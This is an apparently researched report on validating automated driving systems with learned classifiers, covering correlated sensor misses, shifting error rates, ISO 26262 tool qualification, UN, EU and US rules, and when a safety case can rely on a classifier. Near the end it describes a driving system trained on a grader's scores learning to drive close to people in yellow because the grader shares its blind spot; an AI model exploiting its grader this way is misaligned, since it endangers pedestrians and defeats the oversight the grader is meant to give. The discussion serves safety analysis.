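A second sensor or a separately trained model may miss many of the same objects as the first, although developers often hope it will catch them. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured this overlap for a camera detector and a lidar detector on 187,544 annotated objects from the nuScenes driving dataset. The camera detector missed 57.9% of pedestrians and the lidar detector missed 50.8%. Both missed 37.1%, compared with the 29.4% expected if their misses were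 independent. The camera detector missed 73% of the pedestrians that the lidar detector missed, but only 42% of those that the lidar detector found.

Distance explains some of this but not all, since both sensors do worse on faraway objects. Among objects of all types within 10 metres, the two detectors missed the same 5.2%, while 2.9% would be expected if their errors were independent. These miss rates are much higher than a complete ADS would have, because the test includes distant and partly hidden objects and does not combine the two sensors.

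The true dependence may be stronger than these figures suggest, because people labelled the reference objects with the help of recordings from the same vehicle. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), such reference data rarely contain road users hidden from the vehicle's sensors. A pedestrian whom neither sensor recorded is also missing from the table.

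Separately trained models can share errors too. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained pairs of neural networks to recognize either handwritten letters or objects in small photographs. Even when the two networks had different training images, designs and starting weights, the correlation between their errors was 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Using separate training images lowered the correlation, but changing the design made almost no difference.

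If two networks each fail with a small probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both fail with a probability of about

ρ × p + p²

With p = 1%, both fail in 0.01% of cases if their failures are uncorrelated, and in about 0.6%, or 60 times as often, if the correlation is 0.6. The experiments used simple pictures, so the exact correlations may not hold for driving, but the results show that a labelling model isn't independent of the vehicle's perception merely because another team trained it. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly.

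None of these measurements covers the whole chain in the example, from a missed pedestrian to a missing label and an ADS failure. They make such a link plausible, but a developer has to measure how strong it is for its own vehicle and labeller.

This requires a reference that doesn't share the vehicle's weaknesses. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* compares the main options:

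| Reference | Main advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| People label the vehicle's own recordings | no extra equipment | nothing that the sensors failed to record |
| Extra sensors on the vehicle | can reveal faults in the original sensors | an ADS often already has the best sensors available |
| Satellite positioning carried by other road users | accurate to a few centimetres in the open | covers only people and vehicles with the equipment |
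| Drones | few road users hidden behind others | trees and bridges block the view |
| Cameras on buildings and lampposts | better viewpoint, can run for long periods | cover only the places where they are installed |

A cheaper proposal treats what most of the vehicle's sensors report as correct and counts any sensor that disagrees as wrong. It could scale to a whole fleet without human labels, but it fails when most sensors miss the same pedestrian, which is the case that matters here. Faults outside the sensors can have the same effect. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites frozen frames and delays that corrupt the data before the software combines it.

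People who label clips need the raw video as well as any replay of the scene. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), three people with a background in automotive engineering used overhead replays, without camera images, to judge whether automatic emergency braking was justified. If such a replay comes from the vehicle's own object list, a falsely detected object looks as real as any other, and all three can agree on the wrong answer.

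With an independent reference for 1,000 crossings, a team would estimate the failure rate at 4.9%, with a margin of about 1.3 percentage points. A vehicle would have to drive about 2,800 hours to meet that many crossings at the frequency in this example. Roadside cameras at a busy location could record them faster, but pedestrians there may behave differently from those elsewhere. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that detailed labelling costs between about €0.80 and €22.50 per image, based on German wages in 2019 and 5 to 90 minutes of work. Noting whether a pedestrian crosses in a clip takes far less time than outlining every object in an image, so a team should pay for the detail only where the safety estimate requires it.

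### When the data change

A classifier's error rates describe its performance on a particular set of data, and some of them change with the data even if the classifier treats each kind of clip exactly as before. Suppose the developer moves to a city where crossings are three times as common. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the classifier flags 12,670 of a million clips, and the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the correct frequency of 0.3%. But a developer who applies the old precision of 8.3% will estimate that the flagged clips contain about 1,050 crossings instead of the actual 2,700. It is therefore unsafe to reuse an old precision figure whenever the base rate may have changed.

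Recall and the false-positive rate can change too. Suppose the false-positive rate is 1% in dry weather and 2% in rain, where reflections cause more errors. The developer measured the rate in dry weather, but 30% of the new clips are from rainy drives. If crossings still occur in 0.1% of clips, the classifier flags 13,887 clips. Correcting that count with the old rate of 1% gives an estimated frequency of 0.44%, more than four times the true value. A larger archive won't remove this error, because it comes from the wrong false-positive rate and not from chance.

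A change in the mix of situations can have the same effect, even if the weather stays the same. In Cao and colleagues' comparison of camera and lidar, the share of objects that both detectors missed was 19.7% between 10 and 30 metres and 35.2% between 30 and 50 metres. The joint miss rate is therefore 23% if 80% of objects are in the nearer range and 32% if 80% are in the farther range, although neither detector has become worse at any distance.

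When the mix of driving conditions changes, a developer can measure error rates separately for each distance range or type of weather and weight them by the new mix. This works as long as the rates within each group stay the same. Every group needs its own labelled sample, so six combinations of weather and distance need about six times as many labels as one group for the same precision in each. A group that never appeared in the old data, such as snow, has no error rate to reuse.

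Data from a new place can also differ in ways that the groups don't capture. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier on nuScenes to predict which of the two detectors would find an object. When they applied it without retraining to two other driving datasets, its F1 was 9% to 10% lower than that of classifiers trained on those datasets. The loss is modest, but even a small change in the false-positive rate can ruin an estimate of how often rare crossings occur.

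Exposure can depend on the ADS. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception components, gives the example of a vehicle that avoids busy roads because its object detector performs poorly there. If a better detector lets it use those roads, it will meet more pedestrians, and the old exposure figure will be too low.

When the labels come from the vehicle's own perception system, a software update can make the vehicle safer but raise its measured failure rate. Suppose an update allows the vehicle to detect 980 of the 1,000 crossings instead of 950. It detects the 30 additional pedestrians late and fails in 6 of those crossings. It still misses 20 pedestrians and fails in 12 of those cases. The true failure rate falls from 4.9% to 3.7%, but the rate calculated from the labels rises from 2.0% to 2.6% because the labels now include difficult crossings that the vehicle previously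 missed. A developer who relied on the calculated rate might therefore reject the safer version.

To compare two software versions, a team should use the same labeller for both, and the labeller should rely on sensors or video that are independent of the perception software that changed. Otherwise the team has to label a new random sample after every update.

In the crossings example, a new audit of 10,000 clips for each release means watching 28 hours of video. Reviewers can check the same unflagged clips for several scenarios, but each extra label needs its own sample of flagged clips. A sample of 2,300 adds more than six hours per label, so a team with 50 rare scenarios would spend over 300 hours on flagged clips alone. After a minor update, the team could audit fewer labels and use wider limits for the rest, as long as it doesn't assume the old error rates are unchanged.

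## What standards and regulators require of test tools

A developer could release new software without spending those 300 hours checking labels. Whether anyone would object depends on voluntary standards and binding rules, which mostly concern vehicles, simulators and ordinary software tools.

| Document | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 | voluntary standards |
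| ISO/PAS 8800 | voluntary specification |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | not yet in force; will bind the countries that apply it |
| UN global technical regulation on automated driving | takes effect only where a country writes it into its own law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | binding in every member state |
| US federal vehicle standards and incident reporting | binding, but without government approval before sale |

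A voluntary standard can become an obligation if a carmaker writes it into a supplier's contract. Following such a standard can also help a manufacturer show that it has met a binding rule.

### Tool confidence in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. As *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) notes, it covers systematic faults and random hardware failures, and grades risk from A to D. These grades are called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), and D requires the strictest measures. Part 8 of the standard (ISO 26262-8) gives a procedure for deciding how much evidence a team needs before relying on a software tool.

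The team first describes what it will use the tool for, then assesses the *tool impact* (TI). The impact is TI1 if the team can argue that a tool malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part of the vehicle nor leave an existing error undetected. Otherwise it is TI2.

Next comes *tool error detection* (TD), the team's confidence that it would prevent or notice a wrong output. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium and TD3 anything lower. The two ratings together give the *tool confidence level* (TCL):

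| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A higher level means the team needs more evidence about the tool, not that the tool is more trusted. The standard gives no percentages for "high" or "medium" confidence, but a team in doubt should choose the more cautious rating.

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For the other two levels the standard offers four methods, and its preference among them depends on the ASIL of the system under development:

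| Qualification method | Preferred at TCL2 for | Preferred at TCL3 for |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence from earlier use | ASIL A–C | ASIL A–B |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | ASIL A–C | ASIL A–B |
| Validation of the tool | ASIL D | ASIL C–D |
| Development of the tool to a safety standard | ASIL D | ASIL C–D |

### Ordering tests and removing tests

Suppose a team has 1,000 simulated tests, of which 20 would fail. A classifier sorts the tests so that those most likely to fail run first, and the team runs them all before release. If the classifier ranks the tests badly, engineers find some failures later, but they still find all 20 before release. The team can therefore argue for TI1, and so for TCL1.

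The argument holds only if every test runs. A bug in the ordering program could drop two tests from the list, so the team should check that the output list has the same 1,000 test numbers as the input. If a deadline ends the computing time after 600 tests, the classifier has in practice removed the other 400.

The second classifier removes tests on purpose. It selects 300, which include 15 of the failures, and skips 700, which include the other five. Its recall is 75%, close to the estimate for the winner of the 2025 competition. Those five failures could stay in the software, so the impact is TI2, and the confidence level depends on what the team does with the skipped tests:

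- If nobody runs them and no other test covers the same weaknesses, the rating is TD3 and the tool needs qualification at TCL3.
- If the team uses the classifier only for daily builds and runs all 1,000 tests before each release, it can argue for TD1. The same classifier is then at TCL1.
- If the team runs a random 100 of the 700 skipped tests, it has a 54% chance of seeing at least one of the five failures. Any particular failure has only a one-in-seven chance of being in the sample. This is hard to describe as high confidence, and even TD2 would need support from other checks.

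A scenario labeller usually has an impact of TI2 as well. If it misses every motorcycle that cuts in, the team may never write a test with a motorcycle.

The standard refers to a tool's malfunctions, a term that fits learned tools poorly. A classifier that misses a quarter of the failures may contain no bug, so a developer could argue that it has not malfunctioned. That reading would defeat the purpose of the procedure, because a missed failure does the same harm whatever its cause. It is safer to count every wrong label as an erroneous output.

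Some qualification methods suit a classifier better than others. Confidence from earlier use requires a systematic record of the tool's malfunctions, but if the classifier skips a test that would have revealed a failure, there is no record of the mistake. Evidence from earlier use also applies only to the same version of the tool under comparable conditions, and retraining produces a new version. A sound development process makes bugs in the program less likely but does not show how many failures the trained model misses. Developing the tool to a safety standard has the same weakness, and ISO 26262 states that no safety standard applies in full to software tools.

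Validation is the most informative of the four because it tests the tool against stated requirements for its intended use. Suppose a classifier must have a recall of at least 95%. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to identify 59 failing tests in a row, by the same calculation as for miles without a crash. If 1% of tests fail, the team has to simulate about 5,900 tests to obtain 59 failures. The team would have to collect at least some of this evidence again after an update to the ADS.

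### Data and machine learning in the other standards

ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm from insufficiencies rather than malfunctions, for example when a camera works as designed but cannot pick out a pedestrian against low sun. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and gives guidance on shrinking both the known and unknown hazardous groups. A labeller that finds rare events in driving logs can supply evidence for this, but any hazardous scenarios it misses may stay in the unknown group. An annex gives guidance on machine learning but sets no accuracy limits.

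ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, treats data as something to specify, check and maintain throughout development, much like software. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard needs. Checking whether a collection of scenarios is representative is a research problem, and *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a measure that accounts for its own uncertainty.

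ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI inside the vehicle and expressly offers no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, such as a learned labeller or test selector. Its clause on confidence in the tools that developers use to build AI models could matter when a labeller chooses training data for the vehicle's perception. Developers can also apply its advice on data to AI outside the vehicle if no more specific guidance exists. For a test selector, though, the main procedure remains the one in ISO 26262-8, which is not specific to machine learning.

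UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its published scope includes tool qualification, data integrity and validation of the autonomous functions. It has no pass/fail threshold for driving performance. A developer who follows the standard and skips some tests can choose what evidence to offer, but would need to explain in the safety case why the missing results do not undermine the argument.

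### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted one set of technical requirements for automated driving under two treaties, the 1958 and 1998 agreements. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that countries in the 1958 agreement accept, without further controls, vehicles approved in other member countries, while the 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada, has no such mutual recognition.

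The version under the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation No. 185. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation enters into force at the end of that period, about 30 January 2027. With 62 parties, 13 objections would stop it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an entry-into-force date roughly one month after the vote, which does not fit the notice.

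The version under the 1998 agreement is a global technical regulation (GTR). The forum entered it in its registry on the day of the vote, but registration did not make it law anywhere. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to begin its own process for incorporating all or part of the text, and must explain why in writing if it decides that it cannot.

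The main requirements concern the manufacturer's processes and evidence:

- **Safety management system.** The manufacturer must manage safety from development through to use on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft GTR, adds that both internal and external auditors must check this system periodically.
- **Safety case.** UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the GTR, requires a comprehensive case that the ADS can safely perform the whole driving task, with evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads.
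- **In-service reporting.** The manufacturer must monitor its vehicles after deployment and report on their safety. The vehicles must also store safety-relevant data.
- **Credible test environments.** The manufacturer must show that its test environments, including virtual ones, are good enough for the conclusions it draws from them. According to Sidley, authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

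According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Regulation No. 157, by contrast, specifies how long a cut-in must be visible before the vehicle has to avoid it. The drafts' approach can cover far more situations than a list of fixed tests, but it relies more on the manufacturer's own evidence and so on the tools used to produce it.

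A late amendment made the credibility requirement more specific. According to UNECE, experts reviewing the drafts in May 2026 noticed that the drafting group had left out agreed content from an earlier working paper, and they prepared revisions. The final GTR package, dated 10 June, contained a new paragraph, 5.2.1.8.1, which UNECE says requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. UNECE's summary of the changes to Regulation No. 185 (2026) does not list this paragraph, but the two texts are meant to match, so the regulation may already have had an equivalent.

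### Do the UN rules cover learned labelling and test selection?

UNECE's summaries of the regulations and of the draft guidance mention simulation credibility, but not machine learning tools that label scenarios or select tests. The full texts may cover such tools. If they don't, the tools fall under the general requirements for credible testing, safety management and the safety case.

The toolchain paragraph could apply more easily to some classifiers than to others. In SimFusion, a classifier decides whether to use the result from a fast or a slow simulator, so it would be artificial to document the two simulators and leave out the classifier. A test selector is less clearly part of the toolchain, since it only decides which simulations to run. A classifier that labels road recordings does not simulate anything, so a manufacturer could reasonably treat it as outside the paragraph's scope.

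Documenting a test tool's scope and limits would be useful. For a lane-keeping test selector like those in the 2025 competition, the scope might be one car on a flat, empty road, with one driving program and one version of the simulator. The limits would include the selector's estimated recall and any loss of accuracy on roads from another source.

Carmakers and suppliers have argued that the existing approach is sufficient. CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) covers the use of AI to create software and automate tests. When OICA, the international carmakers' association, presented the paper, its expert said that the UN vehicle rules written by then still worked for AI in vehicles. A later proposal, CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025), concerned a statement on AI in the draft GTR, so the adopted text may address AI in general terms.

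General clauses have the advantage of applying to new kinds of tools without an amendment. A manufacturer that must justify its evidence has to do so whether a person, a rule or a neural network selected the tests. But assessors have to know what to ask, because a report of 300 tests and their results can look complete even if it leaves out how many tests the classifier skipped and how many of those would have failed.

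Assessors can also run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. A European Commission proposal, *ADS* (2026), suggests that they consider the ADS feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case when choosing scenarios. Any virtual tests should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. Assessors' tests can expose a wrong verdict on a scenario in the manufacturer's list. If assessors start from that list, they are less likely to discover that a labeller missed a whole class of scenarios, so it would help to take some scenarios from elsewhere.

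In-service reporting raises a similar problem. According to UNECE, the draft guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences". A manufacturer with a large fleet may well use a classifier to search its logs for these events. If the classifier misses an event, the manufacturer doesn't report it to the authority, so the safety record looks better than it is.

The guidance will probably arrive after Regulation No. 185 takes effect. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date. The guidance explains the requirements without adding new ones, so it could describe good evidence for a learned test tool but could not require a minimum recall.

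### The European Union and the United States

EU Regulation 2022/1426 already applies to fully automated vehicles, and a manufacturer needs approval for a vehicle type before selling it. The regulation includes criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains and covers in-use reporting. It lists five properties that make a simulation credible: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Accuracy here means how well the simulation reproduces the data it is meant to match. A simulator could do well on all five even if a classifier removed the most dangerous tests before they were simulated, although an assessor could raise this problem under fitness for purpose.

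The Commission's research service, the JRC, has published technical guidance on judging the credibility of virtual toolchains. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) supplements this guidance with an addendum on testing for type approval and the ODD. The guidance helps authorities apply the regulation but is not binding.

EU law had limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. In March, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules to set the technical requirements for lifting that limit for automated valet parking. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria for the parking tests and can demand extra scenarios, so approval depends less on the manufacturer's own tools. This is practical for a car that drives no faster than 30 km/h in a car park but would be much harder for city traffic.

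The amendment left the criteria for virtual toolchains unchanged but reworded a clause on suppliers. A manufacturer must now have arrangements with any organization involved in developing its ADS, including contractors and service providers, so that those organizations meet the relevant parts of the safety management system. This seems to cover a company that labels driving logs for the manufacturer. The clause doesn't mention labelling error rates, but it would give the manufacturer a reason to ask for them.

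The United States does not require equivalent approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a review of how 81 of these standards apply to new vehicle designs, including those with an ADS. The review concerns whether these vehicles can be shown to meet the standards, and does not cover the classifiers that developers use in testing.

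Companies must also report certain incidents involving automated vehicles. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) sought to extend this requirement for three years, with less paperwork and more focus on safety-critical information. Incident reports can reveal a dangerous vehicle after it enters service, but they don't show which tests a classifier removed beforehand.

The United States voted for the GTR in June. If NHTSA incorporated the paragraph on simulation toolchains into federal rules, American manufacturers would have to document the limits of their simulators. They might also have to document the classifiers that choose the tests, depending on how broadly NHTSA defined a toolchain.

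## Whether a safety case may rest on a classifier

The main standards set no minimum recall for a test classifier, so a developer who relies on one has to defend it in the safety case. Waymo checks such arguments by judging the reasoning from the main claim down and the evidence from the test results up, according to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025). Few others have published anything comparable. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) calls systematic ways of evaluating these safety cases underdeveloped and proposes a three-stage method.

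A classifier's labels can support a safety claim if five premises hold:

1. The labels separate the situations that matter.
2. The reference labels are right.
3. The measured error rates apply to the data that the classifier is now labelling.
4. The classifier's errors are independent of the vehicle's failures, or the developer can limit the dependence.
5. The safety claim survives the worst error rates that the evidence allows.

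None of the five premises is safe to assume. In most cases a developer can replace a premise with a weaker one, but must then label more data or make a more modest claim.

### Do the labels separate the situations that matter?

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman describes two scenes that many label sets would treat as one. In both, a person stands at a stop sign with a hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the vehicle has to wait until the worker turns it to "slow". The tags "pedestrian", "pole" and "stop sign" fit both scenes, so a developer who has tested only the first could count the second as covered.

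A new tag would separate these two scenes, but there are too many combinations of tags to list. Fifty yes-or-no tags form 19,600 groups of three. Koopman expects rare situations to form a "heavy tail", where each is unlikely to appear in the data but their combined risk is too large to ignore.

A developer can reply that some claims hardly depend on labels. A large random sample of driving includes situations that nobody has named, roughly as often as they occur, so it can support an overall failure rate even if the label set is crude. Labels matter more when the developer claims to have tested every class. The developer can then look for classes that may be too broad, such as those in which similar runs end differently and neither the parameters nor inconsistent simulator behavior explains why.

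This reply is weakest for rare and severe events. Koopman compares them to lottery jackpots, because a million tickets are unlikely to include a winner when the odds are 1 in 292 million. A careful developer would therefore claim coverage of a named list of classes rather than the whole operational design domain (ODD).

### Are the reference labels right?

People often disagree about the right label. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three annotators chose the acceptable combinations of speed and lane position in 1,768 driving scenes. All three gave identical answers for 78.5% of the scenes. This measure is strict, since one extra acceptable action counts as a disagreement. Agreement was lower for road hazards, where slowing down, steering around the hazard and stopping can all be reasonable.

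When a classifier's label conflicts with the official record, sometimes nobody can tell which is wrong. In the study of Arkansas crash reports by Bharati and colleagues, all six language models agreed with each other on the collision type in about 70 crashes but contradicted the official record, and the study had no third source to check against.

Reviewers who start from the same draft may all miss the same error, even if they must agree on the final label. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026), OpenAI's model o3 drafted each description, one person reviewed it, and a panel had to accept it unanimously. Disputed descriptions went back for revision and another vote. If o3 overlooked a cyclist, the reviewers might easily do the same. *nuReasoning* (2026), which presents another dataset with human-checked labels, acknowledges that such checks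 cannot eliminate bias from the model or the label scheme.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, offer the best reply. They don't require correct labels, only a limit on how often the labels are wrong:

true failure rate ≤ measured failure rate + share of wrong labels

The formula covers the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a failure. The example is a component inside the vehicle that recognizes stop signs, but the same arithmetic works for a classifier that grades test runs. The developer wants 99.99% confidence that the component misses at most 0.2% of signs. With perfect labels, it must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, it must miss fewer than 64. If 0.2% are wrong, even a test with no misses can't support the claim.

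Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating the share of wrong labels from how well annotators agree. This works only if the annotators label independently. If they all correct the same draft labels, they will agree more often, and the estimate will be too low.

### Do the measured error rates still apply?

An average error rate can be precise and still be wrong for the conditions that matter. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on 24,650 labelled people in driving images. The detector found 65% of them overall and 65% of those in clear daylight, but only 5 of the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

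The obvious remedy is to keep separate figures for each kind of situation, as *CUBICS* does. But somebody or something has to label the situations, and mistakes there can do serious damage. Herd and colleagues imitated such mistakes by moving clear-day results into the fog group. According to their formulas, moving just 1% of the 4,242 clear-day results would raise the estimated recall in fog from 25% to 51%. (The estimate starts at 25% and not 23% because the method begins from a neutral 50%.)

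They conclude that these errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false confidence. But by their own formula, the errors would lower the uncertainty for a rare situation such as fog from 0.083 to 0.030, so the detector's performance in fog would look both better and more certain.

Rare groups are small enough to check by hand. After the mix-up, the fog group would contain about 64 results, which a person could review in an hour or two.

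Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails in conditions that nobody has measured. If 0.05% of its uses fall outside the conditions it was designed for, that share counts against the permitted 0.2%. Together with the 0.1% of wrong labels, this would allow only about 25 misses in the 100,000 images.

Simple checks can reduce the allowance. For example, satellite positioning can show that a car designed for German road signs has crossed into France. Kläs and colleagues are more sceptical about learned detectors of unfamiliar input, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs to test them on.

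### Do the errors coincide with the vehicle's failures?

Kläs and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume independence, because the component is often more likely to be wrong in cases that are hard to label. In fog, the vehicle, the classifier that processes the log and the person who watches the video can all miss the same pedestrian. When errors coincide in this way, the failure rate measured with a labeller that has 95% recall can be less than half the true rate, as the crossings example showed.

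The worst-case formula doesn't require the assumption, but it helps only when the rate of wrong labels is lower than the claimed maximum failure rate. A labeller that misses 5% of crossings can't by itself support a claim that the vehicle fails in fewer than 1% of them.

To support such a claim, the developer needs an independent reference, but it doesn't have to be better than the labeller overall. A camera that covers one junction is useful if it records some of the pedestrians that the vehicle and the labeller both missed.

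### Does the claim survive the worst case?

Five detections in 22 give a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 8% to 45%. If a developer used this detector to count pedestrians in foggy recordings, the true number could be about two to thirteen times the number detected. A safety claim about fog would have to hold at the high end of that range.

Hardly any claim about rare conditions would withstand this treatment, but the developer can still use the result to decide what to do next. Herd and colleagues suggest either collecting more data in fog at dawn and dusk or keeping the vehicle off the road in those conditions. The second option shrinks the ODD, which makes the claim weaker and easier to support.

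A deeper objection is that a low average crash rate is not enough to show that a vehicle is safe. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, treats safety as meeting many constraints at once instead of optimizing a single measure of risk. A vehicle could crash less often than human drivers and still pass every stopped school bus illegally. Few people would call that vehicle safe, even if the claim about its average crash rate held at the classifier's worst error rates.

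A developer can answer Koopman's objection by making a separate claim for each constraint, with its own estimate of how often the classifier misses violations. Excellent recall on lane changes then can't make up for poor recall on school buses. This takes many more labels, but the objection seems right, so a classifier's average accuracy has little place in a safety case.

### Four uses, ranked by the cost of an error

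How much the developer has to prove depends on what the labels are for. The table lists these uses in order of how serious an error would be, from least to most.

| Use | Result of an undetected error | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering tests | engineers find a failure later | every test ran before release |
| Skipping tests | a failure stays in the software | few skipped tests would have failed |
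| Claiming coverage | a whole class of situations goes untested | the classes separate what matters, and people have confirmed examples of each |
| Supplying a failure rate | the main safety figure is wrong | all five premises |

A team can use even a poor classifier to decide the order of tests, so ISO 26262 allows the lowest tool confidence level when every test runs. Using one to skip tests is riskier, but the team can still run a sample of the skipped tests.

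Coverage is harder to check, because a class missing from the list has no tests to sample. Coverage is also weak evidence of performance. A coverage table would mark trucks in fog at night as observed, even though the detector missed the only one in Herd and colleagues' data.

The safety claim uses the failure rate directly, so a later step is unlikely to catch a mistake in it. Methods such as Deep-PrAE, by Arief and colleagues, reduce this risk by ensuring that the classifier can only overestimate the number of failures, if their assumptions hold.

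The ranking has exceptions, because a selector that skips 95% of a test suite can do more harm than one wrong label in a coverage table.

### Finding failures and declaring their absence

Suppose a software version fails 100 of 10,000 simulated tests, and a classifier flags 80 of the 100. Engineers run the flagged tests and fix all 80 failures. The classifier is very useful here, and the engineers do not have to trust its predictions, because the simulator confirms each failure.

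The team then applies the same classifier to the new version, and it flags nothing. With a recall of 80%, the chance that it would miss all of them if five failures remained would seem to be 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. The team might conclude that the software has almost no failures left.

Twenty failures remain, and they are the ones the classifier missed the first time. If neither the classifier nor those tests have changed, it will miss all of them again, so its recall for the current failures is zero. The 80% was measured on a mixture of failures that no longer exists. To learn about the remaining failures, the team has to run tests the classifier did not flag.

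Even with a perfect judge, it is hard to show that severe outcomes are rare enough. Myers and Saigol consider a limit of one severe outcome in 10 million tests. A vehicle exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of completing 10 million tests without one, so that many clean tests would not show that a vehicle meets the limit. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million clean tests. If the judge misses a fifth of severe outcomes at random, it would take about 37 million, and if the judge always misses one kind of severe outcome, no number of tests would be enough.

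### A labeller that is right 99.9% of the time

In a hypothetical set of a million clips, 1,000 show a motorcycle riding between lanes and cutting in. A labeller marks all 1,000 as "following another vehicle" and labels the rest correctly, so its accuracy is 99.9%. The ADS fails in 100 of the motorcycle clips and 100 of the others, so half of its failures are in the 0.1% of clips with wrong labels.

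If the developer counts failures in all the clips, the total of 200 is correct, although engineers may look for the cause in the wrong place. If the developer instead writes tests for each label and weights them by exposure, no test will include a motorcycle cutting in, and the developer will predict 100 failures per million clips, half the true number.

An audit may not reveal the problem. A random sample of 1,000 clips has a 37% chance of containing no wrong labels. A sample of 3,000 contains three wrong labels on average, all on clips of motorcycles. A reviewer who looks at the mislabeled clips will probably notice the pattern, but one who only reports an accuracy of 99.9% will not.

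The labeller can still support a modest claim. Adding the 0.1% of wrong labels to the measured failure rate of 0.01% gives an upper limit of 0.11%, which is above the true rate of 0.02%. The developer may therefore claim that fewer than 1 clip in 500 ends in failure, but not that fewer than 1 in 2,000 do, even though that is also true.

Neither claim would make the vehicle acceptable. It fails in one of every ten encounters with these motorcycles, and Koopman argues that a rare event still needs handling if it can cause severe harm. The wrong labels keep the developer from noticing the problem.

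### One network that drives and grades

Koopman gives the example of a perception system that was trained on fair-weather data and mistakes anything yellow for a road sign. If a developer used such a network both to drive and to grade the driving, it could classify a person in a yellow raincoat as a sign and drive past much too close. When grading the drive, it would make the same mistake and record a pass, because the distance was fine for a sign.

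The classifier could catch every other mistake and still have a recall of zero for driving too close to people in yellow. More driving would only add more passing grades for this mistake. If the developer also trained the driving system to earn good grades from the classifier, the system could learn to drive close to people in yellow, since doing so wouldn't lower its grades.

Such a grader still has some value. Because it runs after the drive, it may catch mistakes that came from a brief or obstructed view. A collision also shows up in the vehicle's acceleration, regardless of what the network recognized. But the grader can't catch near misses that result from something it never learned to recognize.

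Waymo's arrangement is a much milder version of this. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driving system, the simulator and the Critic that evaluates the driving all come from one foundation model. Waymo adapts the model separately for each task, so the Critic and the driver are different networks, but all three systems could still inherit the same blind spot. The Critic also helps to train the driver, flags poor driving on the road and verifies the fixes, so a fault that it can't detect could pass every stage.

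Waymo has other safeguards, including a separate layer in the vehicle that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes this layer as independent, but in the 2025 account, the foundation model produces signals for the check, so a person whom the model never detected might be missing from those signals too. Waymo also uses several methods of evaluation, expert human judgement and feedback from riders and communities. People outside the vehicle provide the most valuable evidence for this problem, because they can report a near miss that no model recorded.

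A developer can look for shared blind spots directly. On a test track, staff can place dummies in unusual clothing, measure how close the vehicle passes and compare the measurements with the grader's verdicts. This finds only the blind spots that someone thought to test, but it doesn't rely on either model to locate the dummy.

### Would people do better?

The usual alternative to a classifier is human review, but people can't review all of a fleet's driving. Waymo drives more than a million miles every week. At 25 miles per hour, a million miles take 40,000 hours to watch, which is a week's work for 1,000 people. Without a classifier, nobody would review most of this driving.

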